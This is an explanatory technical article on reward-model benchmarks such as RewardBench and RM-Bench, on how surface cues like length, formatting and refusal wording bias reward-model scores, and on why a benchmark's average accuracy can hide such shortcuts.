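# Benchmark subsets that reward opposite shortcuts, and what their average score shows

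## What does a reward-model benchmark measure, and what is a shortcut?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who cannot rate the millions of answers that a training run produces. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Errors in the scores affect whatever developers build with them, so researchers test reward models separately, with dedicated benchmarks.

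### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair. In some datasets, the choice comes instead from upvotes on a website or from another language model. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers copy an existing language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to predict the choices.

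The link between scores and choices is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a labeller picks A at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39, exp(1.0) is about 2.72, and the predicted probability that the labeller picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. If the labeller picked B, training shifts the parameters to narrow or reverse the gap.

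The formula has no term for truth, clarity or usefulness. Any property of an answer that helps predict the choice lowers the penalty.

### From scores to accuracy

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of preference pairs that the model should not have seen in training. The reward model scores the two answers in each pair separately. Lambert and colleagues count a win when the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one, and accuracy is the share of wins. Random scoring gives an accuracy of 50%, or 25% on some newer benchmarks that compare one right answer with three wrong ones.

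Before dedicated benchmarks existed, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from the datasets used for training. According to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement between labellers capped accuracy on such sets at between 60 and 70%. Their benchmark favours pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in code or a wrong fact.

Accuracy ignores the size of the score gap, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. It also doesn't show why the better answer won. A reward model can score the better answer higher because of its content, or because of another feature that the better answers in that collection happen to share.

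### Cues, shortcuts and three kinds of pair

In an invented example, a reward model compares two answers to the question "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?" One answer is "1 hour 25 minutes", which is right. The other has a heading, four bullet points and a paragraph on how to subtract times, but gives the wrong time, 1 hour 35 minutes. If the reward model ranks the long answer first, it has made a mistake, and the answer's length is an obvious possible cause.

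Length is a cue here, meaning a surface property of an answer that can predict the label without being what makes the answer better. Formatting and the stock wording of a refusal are also cues. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a cue instead of the content, such as "the longer answer wins". Whether such a rule picks the correct answer depends on how the two answers in a pair differ on the cue.

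| Kind of pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Result of "longer wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: the chosen answer has more of the cue | long and right | short and wrong | always correct |
| Opposed: the rejected answer has more of the cue | short and right | long and wrong | always wrong |
| Matched: both have about the same amount | short and right | short and wrong | 50%, a coin toss |

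Whether a pair is aligned or opposed depends on the cue, so the same pair can be aligned for length and opposed for bold type. Researchers commonly split test sets this way for length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a paper on models that judge answers about images, defines length bias as accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

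Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran an experiment close to the train example. For grade-school maths questions, they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The wrong answer forms a roughly matched pair with the plain correct answer and an aligned pair with the padded one. If length plays no part, accuracy should be the same on both pairs. It differed significantly in all five reward models they tested, though not in the same direction. An older model did no better than chance on the matched pairs but ranked the padded correct answers above the wrong ones at a high rate. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Fein and colleagues connect this preference for shorter answers, which is also a shortcut, to training data that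 developers had curated against verbosity.

### Why reward models pick up cues

Length is the best-documented shortcut. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that always picking the longer answer matches the label in three open preference datasets 55.7% of the time for WebGPT (long answers to general questions, labelled by people), 59.6% for Stack (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and 63.1% for RLCD (synthetic dialogues). These imbalances are modest, but the reward models trained on the data tracked length closely, with correlations between score and length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively across sets of eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, the trained reward model reached only 61.5% accuracy, about six points more than the length rule.

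Singhal and colleagues also followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, and in the overwhelming majority of confident mistakes, the model preferred the wrong answer because it was longer. A small set of easy examples, in which length predicted the right answer, may therefore have had a disproportionate influence on what the model learned.

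One remedy is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

A theoretical account came later. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its penalty has the same logarithmic form as the one above, so the reasoning carries over to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. They assume that labellers respond to content alone and that score gaps are small. In the simplest case, with one content feature and one cue, four averages over the training pairs settle the outcome:

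- m, the average difference in content between the chosen and the rejected answer
- s, the average difference in the cue
- v, the average squared difference in content
- k, the average product of the two differences

The weight on the cue in their solution is then proportional to v × s − k × m. If chosen answers are longer on average, s is above zero and the cue gets weight even when length and content vary independently. If the two differences are correlated, k is not zero, and the cue gets weight even when chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones. The two terms cancel only by coincidence. The correlation may help explain why balancing a dataset by length does not reliably remove the bias.

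All four quantities describe the source of the data and don't shrink as the sample grows, so more comparisons from the same source leave the weight unchanged. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a post on the same work, reports testing a small neural network on pairs with the training correlation reversed. The network scored about 25%, half of what guessing would give, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The researchers also trained a small language model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as the street number were positively correlated with the hotel's real merits. It chose the better hotel 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The correlation in that training set was 0.99, far stronger than any in the length figures above, so the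 experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect usually is.

Small imbalances in real preference data can produce lopsided rankings. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined 700,000 preference pairs in which 2.4% of chosen answers and 1.7% of rejected ones contained bold type. A reward model trained on these pairs scored answers with bold type above the same answers with the bold removed in 95.5% of cases. In a separate test, they started with data containing no lists and added pairs in which only the chosen answer had a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the resulting reward model ranked a list above the same text without one 77.5% of the time, up from 51%.

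When two answers are identical except for bold type, even a tiny weight on bold will decide nearly every pair. A win rate of 95.5% therefore shows that the weight exists and its direction, but not whether it is large enough to outweigh a factual error. Only pairs that also differ in content can show that.

### How far models go beyond people

If people also prefer bold type and lists, a reward model may be right to score them higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models with people on the same pairs of answers. It studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to contain more of it, then rewrote that version to undo the change. These two versions formed a pair, so both carried the marks of rewriting and they differed mainly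 in the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote served as the human preference.

The reward models were all trained on one widely used public collection, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with about half for random choices. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so people on the whole mildly disliked the features the models rewarded.

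The results behind the average differ widely between features. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on list structure, because people liked the lists too. In the training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The training data therefore favoured lists more strongly than jargon, even though the models disagreed with people less often about lists. A hundred pairs per feature with three votes each is a small sample, and some of the disagreement must be noise in the votes, but noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

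### Three claims that are easy to run together

Much of the literature uses "shortcut" to make several claims at once, each of which needs its own evidence. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, for example, describes shortcuts as features that correlate with the labels in the training data, that the reward model exploits, and that do not reflect what its designers intended.

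Counting is enough to show that a cue predicts the labels in a dataset. The 55.7% figure for WebGPT is this kind of result, so it describes the dataset and doesn't depend on training a model.

A correlation between score and length suggests that a model uses length as a cue but doesn't prove it, since the longer answers may also have been the better ones. The stronger test is to change the cue, hold the content fixed and check whether the score changes, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type. The training data alone can't establish whether a model uses a cue. After Zhang and colleagues deleted every training example with bold type, the resulting reward model still ranked the bold version higher 57.5% of the time.

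Calling the use of the cue a mistake requires a standard from outside both the data and the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the human majority as their standard, and by it a strong preference for lists is mostly not an error. Fein and colleagues use correctness, and say their target is the absence of length-driven differences once correctness is held fixed, "not global length neutrality". Singhal and colleagues allow that rewarding length may be legitimate where it brings more information. Some prompts also clearly ask for a long answer. The standard is easy to apply in the train example because one answer is wrong, but for an open-ended request, people may disagree about whether the extra detail is padding.

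A benchmark score is only indirect evidence about these claims. It measures how often a reward model scores the labelled answer above the other answer in a pair, usually averaged over several subsets. A cue may favour the labelled answer in some pairs and the other answer in others, and the balance between the two can differ from one subset to the next. A reward model that relies on the cue will then gain on some subsets and lose on others, and the average may hide the shortcut. When a new version of the model achieves a higher average, it may have become better at judging content, or it may only have changed which cue it favours and how strongly.

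## Which benchmark subsets reward opposite shortcuts?

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first public benchmark built for reward models. Its subsets reward opposite shortcuts largely because their answers come from different sources. In some subsets, a strong chat model wrote the better answer and a weak one wrote the worse, while in others the wrong answer was included because it looks good. RM-Bench, from 2025, sets up this opposition deliberately. The RewardBench results below date from 2024 and are now outdated. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a later reward model at 95.1% on the original RewardBench.

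### Where the RewardBench pairs come from

RewardBench's core set has 2,985 preference pairs in 23 subsets, grouped into four sections called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues say they designed it so that chosen answers are about as long as rejected ones, or shorter. They plot the average lengths but don't list the values, so most of the directions in the table are inferences from how the pairs were built.

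| Subset | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Direction of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat (358)** | | | | |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B | Longer and more formatted answer chosen (inferred) |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B | Average length matched (stated) |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 | Longer answer chosen (inferred) |
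| MT Bench Easy | 28 | Rated 10 out of 10 | Rated 1 | Unclear |
| MT Bench Medium | 40 | Rated 9 | Rated 2 to 5 | Unclear |
| **Chat Hard (456)** | | | | |
| MT Bench Hard | 37 | Rated 7 or 8 | Rated 5 or 6 | Mixed |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | Better answer from existing test sets | Worse answer | Probably as in Chat (inferred) |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | Follows the prompt | Answers a closely related prompt | Polished answer rejected (inferred) |
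| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | Follows the prompt | Answers a similar prompt that GPT-4 wrote | Polished answer rejected (inferred) |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | Follows the prompt | GPT-4 being unhelpful on request | Unclear |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | Follows the prompt | Hand-made trick answer | Polished answer rejected (inferred) |
| **Safety (740)** | | | | |
| Refusals, two subsets | 200 | Refusal | Dangerous or offensive text | Refusal wording chosen (by design) |
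| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Full or partial refusal | Compliance | Refusal wording chosen (by design) |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless answer | Harmful answer | Refusal wording mostly chosen (inferred) |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Compliance | Full or partial refusal | Refusal wording rejected (by design) |
| **Reasoning (1,431)** | | | | |
| HumanEvalPack, six programming languages | 984 | Working code | Same code with a bug | Matched |
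| PRM Math | 447 | Reference solution | Wrong answer from a model | Reference style chosen, probably shorter (inferred) |

AlpacaEval and MT Bench are older collections of chat prompts with answers from many language models. GPT-4 rated the MT Bench answers. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs for testing language models that act as judges, and its four adversarial subsets are meant to fool those judges.

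### Chat against Chat Hard

In the AlpacaEval part of Chat, the two answers mostly come from models far apart in ability. GPT-4 Turbo had won 97.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, and Alpaca 7B had won 26.5%. Such a pairing is hard to reconcile with the stated aim on length. Lambert and colleagues print one candidate pair about baking cookies, in which GPT-4 Turbo's recipe has an ingredient list and ten numbered steps, while Alpaca's is a short paragraph. They dropped the pair for factual errors, but the difference in style is probably typical of the two models. If so, a reward model could do well on this subset by scoring the longer, tidier answer higher.

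AlpacaEval Length partly controls for answer length. Its two source models differ widely in quality, but their answers average almost the same length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters. More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on this subset, so high accuracy in Chat doesn't depend on length alone. But only the averages are close, so one answer in a pair may still be much longer than the other, and the subset doesn't control for formatting.

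Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 319 come from the adversarial subsets of LLMBar. In most of these, the rejected answer is a competent reply to a slightly different prompt. If the prompt asks how to prune an apple tree, the rejected answer might explain well how to plant one. Polish, detail and formatting don't help identify the preferred answer in such pairs, and they mislead when the off-topic answer has more of them. The other 137 pairs are ordinary comparisons. Lambert and colleagues describe LLMBar Natural as similar to the AlpacaEval and MT Bench subsets, and they found that the pairs in MT Bench Hard mostly differed in style, such as length.

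Reward models from 2024 had very different patterns of accuracy on the two sections. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the parts of Chat Hard on the right.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | MT Bench Hard | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 97.5 | 56.1 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 25.0 | 40.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |
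| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 57.2 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |

Tülu-2-DPO-7B was almost perfect on Chat but only slightly better than chance on Chat Hard. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was close to chance on Chat, where most other models did well, yet it beat Tülu by 14 points on Chat Hard. ArmoRM did well on both, so a model can do well on one section without doing poorly on the other.

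Tülu and Qwen are chat models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Such a model can serve as a reward model without further training. Its score for an answer depends on how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under a reference model, normally the same model before DPO. Lambert and colleagues also tried using the trained model's probabilities alone. This raised Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's score by 30.7 points on Chat and lowered it by 29.1 on Chat Hard. Two other Qwen models had similar gains and losses, while the other eleven models in the comparison scored lower on both sections.

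The two runs used the same Qwen models and differed only in the formula that turned the models' probabilities into a score. Changing the formula was enough to swap a strength in one section for a strength in the other. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the answers caused the swap. It also makes the original Qwen profile harder to interpret, because the models' developers didn't document which reference model they had used, and a mismatched reference model distorts the scores.

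### What a score below chance suggests

Starling-RM-34B ranked the right answer higher in 42 of the 134 Neighbor pairs (31.3%). Guessing would get about 67 right, give or take 6, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. The scores must contain information about which answer is labeled "chosen", but they are usually higher for the other answer, so reversing every choice would get 92 pairs right.

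Starling probably responds to some property that the rejected answers have more of. Systematically wrong labels could also produce this pattern, but they are unlikely here because Qwen1.5-14B-Chat agreed with the labels on 83.6% of the same pairs. On LLMBar Natural, where the rejected answer is simply worse, Starling was right 91% of the time. A preference for answers that look good regardless of the prompt would explain both results. General-purpose language models had the same trouble as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 14.9% on Neighbor.

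The property may be something other than length. Lambert and colleagues note that the two answers in an adversarial pair are often written in a similar style, sometimes by the same version of GPT-4, and differ slightly in subject. The property also isn't the same in every subset. Tülu-2-DPO-7B was comfortably above chance on Neighbor but got only 23 of the 92 GPTInst pairs right. It also fell below 50% on GPTOut, where Starling did well. Accuracy on ready-made pairs can't show which property a model is responding to.

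The mixture also affects how to read the Chat Hard score. Starling scores 57.2% overall, but it gets 125 of the 137 ordinary pairs right (91%) and only 136 of the 319 adversarial ones (43%). So the conflict between subsets exists inside Chat Hard as well as between Chat Hard and Chat.

### Refusals, code and mathematics

In the Safety section, the cue is refusal wording, which the benchmark deliberately rewards in some pairs and penalises in others. The chosen answer is a full or partial refusal in 354 pairs. In the 250 pairs of XSTest Should Respond, the prompt only sounds dangerous (it might ask how to describe an assassination in a novel), and the refusal is the rejected answer. A model that always favours refusals therefore does well on the first group and badly on the second. Some of the tested models did lean heavily towards or against refusals.

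Refusal wording matters outside Safety too. The instructions for checking the pairs ruled out refusals as chosen answers in the subsets that test ability. Lambert and colleagues removed one MT Bench pair because its chosen answer to a medical question opened with a disclaimer about being an AI language model. Any refusal in Chat should therefore be the rejected answer. Within Safety, refusals are probably shorter than the answers they are paired with, since declining usually takes fewer words than complying, but that is an inference.

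In the code subsets, the two programs in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Their length and formatting are nearly identical, so these surface cues barely help to tell them apart.

PRM Math carries as much weight in the Reasoning score as the six code subsets combined. Its chosen answers are human reference solutions to questions from the MATH dataset, and its rejected answers are wrong solutions from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. A reward model might tell the two apart by style without checking any mathematics, and the scores suggest that some did. A small OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on PRM Math but only 49 to 68% on the code subsets. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, scored 67.3% on PRM Math and at least 96% on each code subset. The smaller model is unlikely to be so much better than GPT-4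 Turbo at mathematics when it is so much worse at code.

Other models failed in the opposite direction. The reward model from PKU-Alignment's Beaver project scored 8.7% on PRM Math, which means it preferred the wrong solution in 408 of 447 pairs. To be wrong this consistently, the model must have a reliable way of telling the answers apart, just as it would to score 91%. Lambert and colleagues concede that formats in the reasoning subsets may contain spurious correlations.

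The cue is probably the style of the reference solutions, which tend to be terse, while chat models explain each step at length. PRM Math would then reward a preference for shorter answers, like the adversarial part of Chat Hard and unlike most of Chat. The scores are stronger evidence that a cue exists than that it favors shorter answers.

### RewardBench 2: cues found by counting

RewardBench 2, the successor by Malik and colleagues, has six subsets. Factuality, Math and Safety test what their names suggest. Precise IF tests whether an answer obeys exact instructions, Focus tests whether it stays on the question, and Ties contains questions with several equally good answers. Outside Ties, each prompt normally has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right answer above all three. The shortcut of scoring longer answers higher therefore succeeds only if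 the right answer is the longest of the four.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automatically searched each subset of this benchmark separately for cues. Their system gives a language model unlabeled examples and has it propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. It tests whether each pattern is associated with the label, correcting for the number of tests, and keeps only those whose association also holds on a separate 30% of the data. The table gives some of the patterns it kept, with odds ratios in brackets.

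| Subset | Surviving patterns | Associated with chosen answers | Associated with rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | None among the ten listed | Over 300 words (6.39); more than three bullet points (6.11); at least three bold passages (3.50) |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers (2.83) | Adjectives such as "renowned" (1.56) |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words (25.5) | Eight or more line breaks (2.01) |
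| Math | 4 | The phrase "step by step" (3.75) | None |
| Ties | 195 | Bulleted list of under ten words (4.35) | Answer much longer than the prompt (2.00) |
| Precise IF | 0 | None | None |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. In Focus, 82% of answers over 300 words are rejected, so their odds of rejection are 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.56. The odds ratio of 6.39 means that these odds are 6.39 times those for answers of 300 words or fewer. The shorter answers therefore have odds of about 4.56 / 6.39 = 0.71, or a rejection rate of about 42%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that length and label were unrelated.

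Converting the ratio to percentages shows that short answers differ more from the average than long ones do. Three answers in four are wrong in this format, so the 82% rejection rate for long answers is only a little above average. About 58% of short answers are right, compared with an expected 25%. If exactly three quarters of Focus answers are wrong, the figures also imply that roughly four in five are over 300 words, so brevity is rare and informative in this subset. For bold text, the same calculation gives a rejection rate of 81% for answers with at least three bold passages and about 55% for the rest.

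Markdown is the simple markup that chat models use for headings, bold type and lists. In Factuality, answers with Markdown section headers are right 47% of the time, compared with about 24% for answers without them. A reward model that gives higher scores to heavily formatted answers should therefore do somewhat better in Factuality and worse in Focus.

Factuality and Focus are only loosely opposed, though. The pattern in Factuality concerns headers, while the strong patterns in Focus concern bullet points, bold type and length, which often occur with headers but are different cues. Only three patterns survived in Factuality, compared with 163 in Focus. There is also little sign of a conflict over length. Long answers tend to lose in Focus and Ties, and none of the patterns listed for the other subsets favours them. On this evidence, RewardBench 2 as a whole leans against long answers, and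 its subsets don't balance each other out.

In Focus and Ties, long and formatted answers tend to be labelled "rejected". Ravuru and Srivastava present this as recovering known biases of reward models, but the work they cite on length and formatting, by Singhal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, found that reward models favoured such answers. The analysis has therefore found subsets that penalise the known bias, which is useful to know but is different from recovering it.

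Some of the patterns reflect the content that makes an answer right, so they aren't cues in the sense used here. An odds ratio can't separate such content from a surface property. In Ties, names of Harry Potter houses are associated with chosen answers (3.60), presumably because one of the questions asks for them. Apologetic words in Safety are similar, since an answer that rightly declines a request often includes an apology.

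The analysis also doesn't test whether any reward model uses these patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava ran such a test on another task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They rewrote examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. Of ten patterns that survived the statistical search, the language model BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, had no reliable effect on either model, but the test used only 27 rewritten examples and could easily have missed a small effect. Two models trained on the same data can evidently pick up different cues, so the table above shows which shortcuts are possible in RewardBench 2 but not which models use them.

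### A benchmark where length points one way

Not every benchmark has conflicting subsets. Huang and colleagues built theirs for answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens. According to the lengths they publish, chosen answers are longer on average in all five subsets.

| Subset | Prompts | Average length, chosen | Average length, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 227 | 1,463 | 1,013 |
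| Answers from retrieved documents | 239 | 995 | 640 |
| Chat | 332 | 2,286 | 1,719 |
| Writing | 328 | 2,779 | 2,090 |
| Reasoning | 458 | 6,182 | 5,878 |

Favouring length helps a reward model on average in every subset, so no subset exposes this shortcut. Huang and colleagues argue that the length imbalance need not be a bias, because detail matters in long answers and longer ones often contain more useful information. That may be right, but outside Reasoning the labels come from language models. GPT-4o scored the answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the comparisons, so any bias towards length in those models could also have affected the labels.

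Opposite score profiles are a reason to look for opposed cues, but they don't establish that those cues exist. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B scored 87.5% on question answering and 57.3% on answers from retrieved documents, while a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored 59.7% and 77.5%, respectively. These profiles are as opposed as those of Tülu and Qwen on RewardBench, yet the average length difference has the same sign in both subsets. The opposite profiles could come from another cue, different training data or a real difference in what the models judge well.

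### RM-Bench: every pair in both directions

RM-Bench avoids much of this guesswork by varying the cue itself. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes its construction. The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. It starts from pairs of right and wrong answers, all detailed and formatted in Markdown. A language model then rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but in plain text and the other short. RM-Bench compares each of the three versions of the right answer with each of the three versions of the wrong answer, which gives nine comparisons per original pair.

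| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed, plain text | Wrong answer detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed, plain text** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the terms used earlier, Easy comparisons are aligned for style, Normal ones are matched and Hard ones are opposed.

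Each Hard comparison has an Easy counterpart with the same prompt and the styles swapped. If a model is right when the correct answer is detailed and the wrong one is short, but wrong when the styles are swapped, the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference, as it could when comparing Chat with Chat Hard. The grid also separates length from formatting, two cues that usually occur together. Comparing a short answer with a detailed one in plain text mainly tests the effect of length, while comparing detailed plain text with detailed Markdown mainly tests the effect of formatting. Merging the cells into Easy and Hard loses that distinction.

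Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, on a widely used public set of preference pairs. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy was 70.6% when the two answers matched in style (Normal). Giving the right answer the more elaborate style raised accuracy by 17 points to 87.6% (Easy), and giving it to the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 28 points to 42.4% (Hard), which is below chance.

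The design depends on rewriting that changes only an answer's style. A short version may omit a step or fact that made the right answer better, or the sentence that contained the error in the wrong answer. Part of the gap between Easy and Hard could then come from changes in content. The Normal split helps somewhat, because a reader can use it to check whether accuracy is lower when both answers are short than when both are detailed.

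The grid also doesn't cover refusal wording. RM-Bench's safety domain contains some prompts that a model should refuse and others that it should answer, so a reward model that favors refusals scores higher on the first group and lower on the second. No prompt can belong to both groups, because whether to refuse depends on the request. As in RewardBench, the opposed pairs therefore use different prompts, and a gap between the two groups' scores may partly reflect how hard those prompts are.

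## What does the average show when shortcuts conflict?

RewardBench ranks reward models by a single average score, so the points a reward model gains by following a cue on some subsets can offset the points it loses on others. The simple mathematical model below illustrates this with invented values of q and b.

### Two numbers for a reward model

Take one preference pair and subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. Suppose the gap is

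gap = q + b × s + noise

The content sensitivity q is how strongly the scores favour the better answer when the cue is equal in both answers. The cue weight b is how strongly the scores respond to the cue. If the cue is length, a positive b favours longer answers and a negative b favours shorter ones. The term s is +1 for aligned pairs, −1 for opposed pairs and 0 for matched pairs.

The noise covers everything else that varies from pair to pair, such as how subtle the error in the worse answer is. It doesn't mean that the reward model is random. We assume the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so q = 1 means that the content advantage equals one standard deviation of the noise.

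The reward model is right when the gap is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(q + b × s), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. Accuracy is therefore Φ(q + b) on aligned pairs, Φ(q − b) on opposed pairs and Φ(q) on matched pairs. For reference, Φ(−1) is 15.9%, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

When q = 1 and b = 1, the effects of content and cue add on aligned pairs, so accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. They cancel on opposed pairs, which reduces accuracy to Φ(0), or 50%.

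### Equal weights

If aligned and opposed pairs carry equal weight, the average score is the mean of Φ(q + b) and Φ(q − b). Models with very different values of q and b can therefore get the same score.

| Model | q | b | Aligned | Opposed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the cue | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |
| Favours the opposite | 1 | −1 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Unbiased, weaker on content | 0.64 | 0 | 73.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
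| Very biased, stronger on content | 2 | 2.06 | 100.0% | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| Unbiased | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Changing the sign of b only swaps the accuracies on the two subsets. If retraining made a model favour short answers as strongly as it had favoured long ones, the average wouldn't change. The average also can't separate q from b, since the third and fourth models have almost identical scores despite a threefold difference in content sensitivity.

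For any positive q, the average is highest at b = 0, where it equals Φ(q), and it falls towards 50% as the bias grows in either direction. As b rises from zero, accuracy increases on aligned pairs and decreases on opposed ones, at rates given by the height of the bell curve at q + b and q − b, respectively. The curve is highest at zero, and q − b is closer to zero than q + b when q and b are positive, so the loss is larger than the gain. The same argument applies in mirror image for negative b. An average of 73.9% therefore requires a q of at least 0.64, but q could be much higher.

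A small bias barely lowers the average score. With q = 1 and b = 0.2, accuracy is 88.5% on aligned pairs and 78.8% on opposed ones, a gap of almost ten points, but the average is only half a point below an unbiased model's. On a test with 456 pairs, the size of RewardBench's Chat Hard section, the standard error of a score near 84% is about 1.7 points, so a half-point drop in the average would be too small to detect.

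Larger biases make an improvement in the average harder to interpret. Removing the bias from the first model in the table raises its average from 73.9% to 84.1% with no gain in content sensitivity, q. Keeping the bias and raising q from 1 to 1.5 gives about the same average, 84.3%. Even if q falls to 0.8, removing the bias (b = 0) still raises the average to 78.8%.

The separate accuracies contain what the average loses. Write Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of Φ, which turns an accuracy back into a position on the bell curve. Then

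q = [Φ⁻¹(aligned accuracy) + Φ⁻¹(opposed accuracy)] / 2

b = [Φ⁻¹(aligned accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(opposed accuracy)] / 2

Accuracies of 97.7% and 50% correspond to positions 2 and 0, which gives q = 1 and b = 1. The calculation doesn't work when an accuracy is exactly 0% or 100%, and it depends on the assumption that q is the same on both sides.

### Unequal weights

Few benchmarks give the two kinds of pair equal weight. Let w be the share of the weight that falls on aligned pairs, and leave matched pairs aside, since the cue has no effect on them. The average is then

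w × Φ(q + b) + (1 − w) × Φ(q − b)

To find the b with the highest average, we hold q fixed at a positive value and look at how the average changes with b. We write φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2).

1. The slope of the average is w × φ(q + b) − (1 − w) × φ(q − b). At the maximum it is zero, so w / (1 − w) = φ(q − b) / φ(q + b).
2. Inserting the formula for the bell curve turns the right-hand side into exp([(q + b)² − (q − b)²] / 2).
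3. The difference of the two squares is 4qb, so the condition becomes w / (1 − w) = exp(2qb).
4. Taking logarithms gives b = ln(w / (1 − w)) / (2q).

The slope is positive below this value and negative above it, so the maximum is at this value. When w = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so the best b is zero, as found earlier. For any other mixture, the best b is a bias towards the side with more weight.

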